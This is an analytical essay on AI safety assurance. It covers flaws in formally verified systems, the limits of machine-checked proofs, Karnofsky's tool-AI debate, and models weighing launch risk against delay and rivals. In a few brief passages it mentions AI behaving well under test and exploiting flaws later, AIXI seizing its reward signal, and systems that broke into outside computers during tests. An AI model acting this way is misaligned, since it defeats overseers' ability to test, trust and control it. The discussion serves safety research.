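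A second safety argument helps if it does not share the first one's weak points. The safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider used several arguments about black holes. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they did not, they would keep an electric charge that made them detectable by their effects on stars. It also argued that even neutral, stable black holes would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and either would be enough to show safety, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. Two proofs of the same specification do not protect against a mistake in that specification.

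### Proved systems that failed, and parts that held

OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that outsiders cannot read them or alter them unnoticed. It appeared in 2004 with a proof of security and became an international standard in 2009. Cryptographers had studied it extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proofs. Then Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, published a practical way to forge messages.

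The proof treated OCB2 as a structure built on a component called XEX*, which is secure only when used within certain technical limits. OCB2 sometimes used it outside those limits, so the component's security theorem did not apply, as Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) explain in a longer paper of the same title. The two researchers who published the first forgeries had found a small gap while rereading the proofs for educational purposes, and had tried to repair it because they believed the design was sound. About two weeks after they published, another researcher showed that attackers could also break the secrecy of messages, and three days later someone else recovered complete messages.

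A false security theorem passed expert review and went undetected for 14 years, even though the design was compact and security was precisely defined. The mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". However, this is a single, conspicuous case, and the attacks do not work on the related methods OCB1 and OCB3.

Proofs that a machine has checked are less likely to contain such a mistake. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at what goes wrong in programs that have them. They chose three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers even if some of them crash. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code, fed the programs awkward inputs, imitated network and disk faults, and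 compared the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that a request from a user always arrives in one piece, so one that arrived in two pieces crashed the server. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
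- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The team disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool misread an error message and reported that any program had passed, including a program that asserted a plain falsehood.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the team searched for such bugs for more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do far more and have many more users. They suggest the difference arises because a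 programming mistake in a proved part can survive only if a matching mistake in the specification or the checker hides it.

IronFleet's developers did not regard the missing rule about duplicates as a bug, because they understood the technical term in their specification differently. Two groups of experts therefore expected different things from the same formal text.

The results for CompCert, a compiler, are the most favourable to proof. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert has a machine-checked proof that the main stages of its translation preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it against other compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results.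 A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them, CompCert, had been partly proved correct. The first mistranslation found in it, of a simple comparison of two numbers, and five similar bugs were in a part the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of one type of processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, though they found some there in every other compiler. After CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover more of the compiler, six processor-years of further testing of the development version produced no mistranslations.

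Testing remained useful afterwards. In a comment on Regehr's post *Trust, But Verify*, someone familiar with CompCert's development wrote that Csmith had found several missing cases in later versions. In these cases the compiler stopped with an error message, which is inconvenient, but a mistranslation could go unnoticed in a vehicle or medical device.

All four verified systems had serious bugs, so the chance of a flaw in a claim such as "this program is correct" was much higher than 1%, though the sample is small and three of the four were prototypes. The bugs were survivable because they caused crashes, wrong results or lost data in tests, and developers could repair them. Estimates for AI systems depend heavily on whether people would also be able to repair flaws in them.

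### What machine-checked proofs settle

AI systems increasingly write proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can rely on these proofs without trusting the AI, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. One program that checks MetaMath proofs is about 300 lines long. A company could therefore ask an untrusted AI for a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, run the checker, and discard the program if the proof fails. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They expect that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily.

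Checking a proof by machine largely settles whether the theorem is true. A proof checker would have rejected the argument for OCB2, because it requires proof that a theorem's conditions hold before the theorem can be applied. But the checker and the software around it have to work. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faults in the verification tools were outside the part that reasons about proofs, and they note that such faults matter more if the programmer is an adversary. An AI that searches hard for anything the tool will accept might find a fault in the tool instead of a proof.

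Even a perfect checker does not establish whether a theorem's assumptions are true. A clear example from computer science is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition requires at least one of three simple statements to be true or false as specified. Trying every combination of true and false for n statements takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. Many researchers proved that other problems are also hard if the hypothesis is true.

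The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and one of its models found the central method without human input.

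The older results are still correct theorems about what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Since it is false, they no longer give any reason to think that the other problems are hard. A proof checker could have approved all of them the day before the hypothesis was refuted. This matters for safety because some researchers would accept a safety proof that relied on an open conjecture in which mathematicians have great confidence, such as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. The signature in QACI likewise depends on the AI being unable to do some calculation.

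The specification is harder to get right for an AI than for a compiler, because small mistakes in a goal can matter a great deal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove this for a simplified world with a finite number of states. People assign each state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the AI's values match theirs on all but a certain share of the states, and the AI then steers the world towards the states it values most. Cross and colleagues ask when values that meet this guarantee could still be catastrophic, meaning that with enough power the AI would always bring about what people value least.

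If people don't consider any state perfect, and don't value all states equally, an AI that misjudges only one state can still choose the worst one. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction where an AI controls two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1 would choose the crash, despite being right about three-quarters of the outcomes. With ten switches there would be 1,024 outcomes, and an AI could be right about 1,023 of them and still choose the worst.

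The result is less severe if people consider several states perfect. Suppose people consider 20 out of 100 states perfect and use at least three different values overall. The AI would then have to be wrong about at least 21 states, because it must undervalue all 20 perfect ones and overvalue a bad one. The theorem shows that catastrophic values could pass the requirement, but not that training is likely to produce them, and it assumes that the AI's power to pursue its goal grows without limit. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard an AI optimises, for instance by having it choose from the better actions instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

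World models can also leave something out. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the behaviour of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. The designers made this mistake even though they knew the stakes were high and worked in a field where models are unusually good.

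To look for such mistakes in a specification, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification does not require whatever the damage removed. Their complete set of tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers can run tests like these safely on a data store, but they could safely run only some of them on a system that might be able to escape control.

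### Karnofsky's objection and MIRI's replies

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that nobody should activate a powerful AI on the strength of a formal argument. The institute, which later became MIRI, was seeking a mathematical theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had an AGI much more intelligent than any human and a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He estimated a more than 90% chance that switching the AGI on and letting it reshape the world would lead to an outcome about as bad as if nobody had tried to make it friendly.

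He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and offered a comparison by the researcher Wei Dai. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often publish a proof of security and later discover that the proof or their formal definition of "secure" is wrong. Proving an AGI friendly looks harder, and there would not be decades to improve the technique. OCB2, which failed six years later, illustrates Dai's first worry, that the proof itself is wrong.

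Karnofsky thought that even this understated the danger. The programmers might fail to express their values correctly in mathematics, or they might express them exactly and the values could prove disastrous. Or the goal might be fine, but the AGI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that showed up only after it had changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Underlying these objections was his view that complex plans made without feedback, as this one would be, usually fail.

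If any flaw would be fatal and a sound argument would guarantee a good outcome, Karnofsky's 90% implies that the argument is flawed more than 90% of the time. That is far above the error rates that Ord and colleagues derive from journals, but it is not absurd given that all four verified software systems had at least one flaw. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a typical flaw would be fatal. Some expect that an AI that accepts correction roughly as it should would help people fix its remaining faults, in which case many flaws would be survivable. Cross and colleagues' theorem excludes this possibility because it assumes an AI that pursues its goal to the limit once training ends.

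Karnofsky proposed an alternative he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. An AGI built in the same way would work out which action best served some purpose and explain its reasoning, and people would decide whether to act. They could use it to test a proposed goal safely before giving that goal to any system that acts by itself.

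Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and largely accepted that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) focused on the tool alternative, arguing that a tool would need much of the same mathematics as an agent, such as a way to predict the world and to identify the user within that prediction. Someone would also have to write down which suggestions count as good, even though "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English.

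In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks a tool how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool truthfully replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and correctly predicts that the patient will commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. A tool scored on the accuracy of what the user believes could give that answer. A tool scored on results could tell the patient something false that led to a result it rated well. People could not always check a tool's suggestions either. For example, nobody can tell from reading a DNA sequence whether the protein it produces will cure cancer.

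He also thought either design required the skill of looking at mathematics and seeing what it would do in the real world. For example, someone with this skill can read the equations of AIXI, an idealised AI that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined exactly, and see that it would try to seize control of its reward signal. Yudkowsky held that proving an AI stays stable as it rewrites itself would not guarantee safety but would give the project a chance, and that trying to manage without any proofs would guarantee failure.

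This meets part of Karnofsky's objection. It accepts that a proof is not enough, and it explains why an error in a tool could be as hard to spot as one in an agent. But it offers no substitute for the feedback he considered essential, and no reason to put the chance of a bad outcome much below 90% after 100 experts have approved the proof. His expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool has also held up poorly, since companies now build systems to act by themselves, including the ones that broke into outside computers during tests.

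### Proofs as evidence of understanding

People who say that powerful AI needs a proof of safety may mean that launching without one would be irresponsible, given the stakes. They may also mean something much stronger, that launching without one would almost certainly end in disaster. One argument for the stronger claim is that researchers who understand why a system is safe can usually prove something about it, so if they cannot, they probably do not understand it well enough to predict what it will do.

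We can prove that a program always sorts lists correctly without examining every possible list. The proof relies on the fact that a list is sorted if each item is no larger than the next, and a programmer needs the same fact to write a good sorting program. Once people have that idea, the proof takes a modest amount of extra work. Some people expect the same for alignment. They think the difficult part is finding out precisely what "aligned" means, and that a proof would then follow without much more trouble.

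They also point to ordinary engineering. A bridge engineer can make a beam twice as strong as the calculations require because the engineer knows which quantity matters. AI developers have no equivalent quantity to double. On this account, the main reason to trust a bridge is that engineers understand the forces on it, and tests mostly catch unforeseen phenomena and slips such as mixed-up units.

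Critics reply that much of the trust in cars and rockets comes from crash tests and wind tunnels. They also doubt that concepts such as deception can be defined exactly enough for a proof, though people can often recognise a clear case without a definition. Someone could examine Alice and Bob's conversations and judge whether Bob is manipulating Alice, but probably could not prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone. Most confidence in daily life comes without proof, such as a passenger's confidence that they will catch a flight.

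The argument for proof is strongest when an opponent is looking for loopholes, since an intelligent opponent may find the one case that nobody tested. Critics partly accept this, but think other evidence could show that an AI is not working against people in the first place. They argue that an AI would have to learn to work against people at some point, and that people might notice when it did. Defenders of proof answer that an AI could behave well while it was weak and find ways to exploit a flaw in its goal only when it became more capable.

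AI-written proofs complicate the defenders' case that a proof is valuable because whoever found it must have understood the system. A proof that an AI found and a machine checked may be correct without any person understanding why. Its conclusion is just as reliable if its assumptions hold, but the proof is weaker evidence that the developers could recognise a missing assumption. People can sometimes come to understand such a proof afterwards, as researchers began to do when they simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An evaluator could test whether developers understand a safety proof by weakening one of its assumptions in a simulation and asking them to predict, before the simulation runs, how the system will fail.

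## How should the risk of failure be weighed against the cost of waiting?

A developer can wrongly believe that a safety method works (a false positive) or wrongly reject one that would have worked (a false negative). Worley (2019) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that researchers should prefer false negatives. Worley expects AGI to bring either enormous benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. A false negative delays the benefits, which Worley treats as a comparatively small loss, but a false positive loses them permanently.

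This does not settle how sure a developer must be. Suppose that a false positive is K times as bad as a false negative and that the method works with probability p. The expected loss from relying on the method is (1 − p) × K, and the expected loss from rejecting it is p. Relying on it is better only if

p > K / (K + 1)

If relying on a method that fails (a false positive) is nine times as bad as rejecting one that works (a false negative), a researcher should rely on the method only if they are more than 90% sure it works. If a false positive is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. A researcher who is 60% sure of a method should rely on it only if a false positive is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative.

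K is large only under three assumptions. Failure has to be close to total, since a flaw that people can repair does much less harm. Delay has to do little harm, and that depends on who is counted: a decade of waiting barely shortens a human future of millions of years, but it matters a great deal to somebody who will die during that decade. Other dangers also have to stay small during the delay, because a nuclear war could prevent the postponed success altogether.

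Worley also suggests comparing methods by their assumptions, since each extra one is another way to fail. Where researchers cannot avoid making an assumption, they should pick the one that does the least harm if it is false. In one of Worley's examples, an AI that assumes moral facts exist might adopt a false moral belief and override what people want, whereas an AI that leaves the question open can still learn from moral facts if there are any. By the same reasoning, a safety proof with few assumptions may be a better bet than one that promises more but rests on more assumptions.

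### When another year of waiting stops being worthwhile

We need to compare the harms of waiting another year with the benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimalist model of the choice between launching and waiting, which Binder published in 2021. The background risk, λ, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe while people wait, for example from engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. The launch risk, r, is the one-off chance that deploying a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, because the system can protect people from the other threats.

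Humanity gets through T years of waiting with probability e^(−λT), and a launch at that point succeeds with probability 1 − r(T). The overall chance of a good outcome is therefore

e^(−λT) × (1 − r(T))

Waiting longer lowers the first factor and raises the second. For people who have survived so far, the cost of waiting is λ(1 − r) per year, the background risk multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. The gain is the yearly fall in launch risk. If safety research reduces that risk at a steady proportional rate α, the gain is αr per year. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

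αr = λ(1 − r), so r = λ / (λ + α)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, people should launch once the launch risk falls to 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. At a launch risk of 5%, another year of research would remove about 0.5 percentage points of launch risk and add about 0.1 points of background risk, so people should wait. At a launch risk of 0.5%, the year would remove only 0.05 points and still add about 0.1, so they have already waited too long.

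The wait can be long. If the launch risk starts at 50%, it takes about 39 years to fall to 1%. People would run about a 4% risk of some other catastrophe in that time, but their overall chance of a good outcome would be about 95% instead of 50%. A higher background risk or slower research raises the launch risk that people should accept:

| Background risk per year | Safety progress per year | Launch risk to accept |
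|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the first two columns matters, so a tenfold increase in background risk has the same effect as slowing research tenfold. People can also disagree about λ because they count different things as a catastrophe. A government that fears defeat in war might set λ at 1% a year when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. It would then launch once the risk of failure fell to 9%, so a new safety technique that cut that risk from 20% to 8% could prompt a launch that humanity would do better to postpone.

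If safety research makes no progress at all, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 100%, because a constant background risk would eventually cause a catastrophe anyway. Even a very poor gamble is then better than waiting forever. This assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk. Someone who expects better treaties or medicine to make the world safer has no reason to accept the conclusion.

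### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom models only which launch date would be best for people who already exist, and he explicitly leaves out future generations. He rejects the comparison of AGI with Russian roulette and instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

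(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that bound depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the bound would be 33%. The bound also doesn't show whether launching now is better than waiting. A 90% risk passes the test, but waiting would be much better if a few years of research could bring the risk down to 10%.

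The timing models address that choice. The formula has almost the same form as Binder's, but the background risk is now the ordinary death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. This is 25 times the 0.1% used above. With safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable launch risk rises from about 1% to about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for a range of cases, some of which are shown here:

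| Safety progress per year | Launch risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before deployment is short when safety research is fast, because most of the risk reduction comes early, and when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk little. A long wait is best when research speed is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

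Bostrom then adjusts the model in several ways. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the distant centuries count for less and caution becomes more attractive. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait increases from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the last, it becomes 4.4 years. Even with all three adjustments, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait about eight years and then launch, still with about a 21% chance that everyone dies.

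Another version drops the assumption of steady progress. Once AGI exists, researchers are no longer limited to studying weaker systems. They can study the AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. If AGI became available today with a launch risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, the combined length of the first two periods, and it would cut the risk roughly in half. At a risk of 5% the best pause would be under four months, and at 80% it would be over six years.

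In this model, if AGI is still some years away, it is often best to reach it sooner and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that research on the finished system is much more productive than research before it exists. Those who share Yudkowsky's view would doubt that, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only while it is confined. Bostrom also warns that a badly organised pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers.

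The case for haste rests largely on the deaths that would happen during a delay, so preventing those deaths by other means would weaken it. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI became available, the best pause at an 80% risk would lengthen from about six years to 18.

### What passing tests can show

In all these models the developer knows the launch risk, but a developer with an unvalidated method does not, and part of the value of waiting is finding out what it is. Bostrom's last model includes this uncertainty. When AGI arrives, the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The developer tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

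The best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the true risk on arrival was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, where research stays productive for longer, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. Testing increases expected value by only 0.06% to 3.6% across eight scenarios, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

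The policy works because dangerous systems fail more tests than safe ones. A simpler, invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a method has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound method passes every test, and an unsound one passes each test with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. One failure would prove the method unsound. After n passes in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

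P(sound) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

Ten passes bring the probability to about 90%, and it takes 21 to reach 99%. The next table compares these figures with those for tests that unsound methods are more likely to pass.

| Tests passed | Unsound methods pass 80% | Unsound methods pass 95% | Unsound methods always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 56% | 50% |
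| 10 | 90% | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 50% |

Developers can move from the second column to the third without noticing. If they patch the method after every failure and rerun the same tests, the method gets better at passing those tests whether or not it becomes sound. Repeating a test under the same conditions also adds little evidence, because the passes are not independent.

The last column describes a flaw that appears only after deployment, either because the system hides it during tests or because it matters only once the system has more power than any test allows. A sound method and one with this flaw are both certain to pass, so passing is not evidence for either, and the probability that the method is sound would still be 50% after a thousand passes.

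A real developer would not know which column applied. Suppose the method has a 50% chance of being sound, a 40% chance of having an ordinary flaw that passes 80% of tests, and a 10% chance of having a flaw that tests cannot reveal. After ten passes, the probability that it is sound is about 78%. Further passes cannot raise it above 83%, which is 50 / (50 + 10), because they can nearly rule out the ordinary flaw but not the hidden one.

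Going further requires evidence that would look different if there were a hidden flaw. A checked proof that covers untested conditions could provide this evidence if its assumptions hold, and so could examining the system's internal workings. Developers can also measure their tests by planting known flaws and counting how many the tests catch, much as Fonseca and colleagues did to find gaps in specifications. This gives a figure for the 80%, at least for the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

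### Objections to the calculation

Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly object to what it leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, notes that Bostrom's earlier work was among the most influential in arguing that extinction is so bad because of the many people who might otherwise live. Haggstrom thinks a researcher is responsible for which question he answers first, even if he states its limits, and fears that policymakers will treat the answer as advice.

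Several readers made similar complaints in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the narrow perspective is the right one overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

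The critic's distinction matters because even a slight concern for future generations removes most of the argument for launching quickly. Another commenter rebuilt the timing model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. With the 10% sacrifice, they would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. In every case that Bostrom's table covers, the sacrifice would delay the launch by at least four years.

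A second complaint is that people want things other than long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit, one of the commenters, mentioned that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait, concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. He has not written that analysis, which would probably favour waiting longer.

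Haggstrom suspects, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to act on the calculation anyway, and would want most of the world's people to consent first. One commenter countered that falling birth rates and politics focused on the present show that people care mainly about those already alive. Both sides offer little evidence about what people want, and behaviour under ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to how people would feel about risking extinction.

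Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% risk that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal appalling, yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first because it guarantees survivors. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that organising a lottery in which people die may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even when the numbers match. The comparison still shows that a rise in average life expectancy is weak evidence that a risk is acceptable.

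The calculation also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. One commenter raised the possibility that only 3,000 billionaires would. In that case, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable launch risk would drop from 97% to about one in 80,000.

Some readers thought the inputs were arbitrary, especially the 1,400 years. Bostrom agreed that he had picked that number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high risks. He said that his later models do not favour an immediate launch in every ordinary case, even if people could live for a billion years, and asked readers not to dwell on exact figures. One commenter found an error in the table of waiting times. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 31.4 years, not the 14.3 listed.

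The more important inputs are the launch risk and the speed of safety progress, and estimates of both vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. Another group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they give only a rough idea of the range. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today would be zero at a launch risk of 5%, about three years at 25% and about 13 years at 75%. In Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1%, the corresponding waits would be about 16, 32 and 43 years.

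Gan, an economist, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan therefore works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict oversight would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If that oversight amounts to a 12-month pause, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% a year, to produce that reduction. Using this faster rate in Binder's model lowers the acceptable launch risk from 1% to 0.1% and, for a starting risk of 50%, shortens the wait from 39 years to about six.

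In Gan's scenario, a regulator sets a ceiling on monthly risk, which the most advanced system would exceed 57-fold without any safety research. Research would have to halve the risk almost six times to meet the ceiling. At the fitted level of research productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months if a company used all its computing power for it, or at least 17 months in total. Gan also sets a deadline of 30 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. If research were less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline, so a regulator who cannot rule that out cannot honestly promise both.

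### What this means for a method that is only promising

We can combine the testing example with the models of waiting. Suppose the method has a 50% chance of being sound, any flaws are of the ordinary kind, and an unsound method would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time. The launch risk then starts at 45%. Suppose the developer can also run ten tests a year, which would expose about 89% of unsound methods.

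| Tests passed so far | Launch risk now | Risk that another year of testing would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 0.11% | 0.10% |

Each year of delay means a loss of about 2.5% from ordinary deaths for people alive today, so on Bostrom's assumptions the developer should launch once the method has passed 20 tests. With Binder's background risk of 0.1%, the developer should continue to about 30. These figures are slightly biased towards waiting, because a developer who discovers a flaw still has to find another method. But the two approaches agree about the first two years, even though Bostrom's ignores future generations. A method with a 50% chance of working is far from either stopping point, because the early tests remove the most risk.

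The two approaches can disagree once further tests no longer reduce the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there was a 10% chance of a hidden flaw at the start. After 30 passes the launch risk is still about 15%, and more tests will not lower it. The decision then depends on how quickly other work could lower it, such as a better proof or a closer look at the system's internal workings. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. When only a catastrophe to humanity counts, a year's delay does as much harm as about 0.1 points of launch risk, so waiting is clearly better. When only the deaths of people alive today count, the harm is equivalent to about 2.1 points, so launching is better. If the work could halve the risk each year, both approaches would favour waiting.

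If the developer could not reduce the risk at all, both would favour launching at 15%, so running out of ideas would justify a launch. The rate of progress should count everything anyone could do to make a launch safer, including work on a different method. A developer stuck at 15% has a reason to check whether another approach has a better chance of reaching 1%, and should launch only if none does and the cost of delay is high enough to justify the risk.

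The developer needs to estimate how fast validation is progressing as well as how likely the method is to work. Recent results are some guide to the rate of progress. If reviewers are still finding serious flaws every month, the remaining risk is probably high and the work is productive, and both are reasons to wait. If they have stopped finding any, the risk may be low, or their tools may be unable to detect the flaws that remain. Before they have a finished system that they are eager to use, developers can decide which results would lead them to launch, keep working on the method or abandon it.

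## Does it change the answer if a rival is about to launch something less safe?

The timing models of Binder and Bostrom leave out competitors, so in them the main danger of waiting is small and steady. A developer who expects a rival to launch first may face a much larger danger. Suppose the rival's system would cause a catastrophe with probability q, and the developer's own system, which relies on an unvalidated formal method, would cause one with probability p. If p is lower than q, launching first looks like the least bad option, even if p is far higher than the developer would accept without a rival.

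Similar reasoning has long been part of the case for building advanced AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he and his co-founders started Anthropic. He thinks building AI too fast is reckless, but refusing to build it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments.

### What the simple comparison leaves out

Comparing p with q assumes that the rival will certainly launch. But the rival's system may fail internal tests, a government may step in, or the rival may agree to wait. Waiting also gives the developer time to find flaws, which lowers p. And launching may prompt the rival to launch at once for fear of being shut out.

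In an invented example, q is 50% and p is 30%. The rival has a 50% chance of holding back for the next year, and a year of validation would halve the developer's risk to 15%. If the developer launches safely, there is a 40% chance that the rival launches too before anyone can stop it. The developer would not launch in response to a rival's launch. Each row of the table adds one consideration to those above it and shows the resulting chance of catastrophe.

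| What the developer takes into account | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only p and q | 30% | 50% |
| The rival may hold back | 30% | 40% |
| Waiting halves the developer's own risk | 30% | 32.5% |
| A launch may provoke the rival | 44% | 41% |

In the last row, launching now has a 30% chance of failing directly. In the other 70% of cases, there is a 40% chance that the rival launches too, and half of those launches fail, which adds 14 points for a total of 44%. If the developer waits, the rival launches first half the time, with a 50% risk of failure. The other half of the time, the developer launches a year later with a 15% risk of its own, and the danger of provoking the rival raises this to 32%. The average risk of waiting is therefore 41%.

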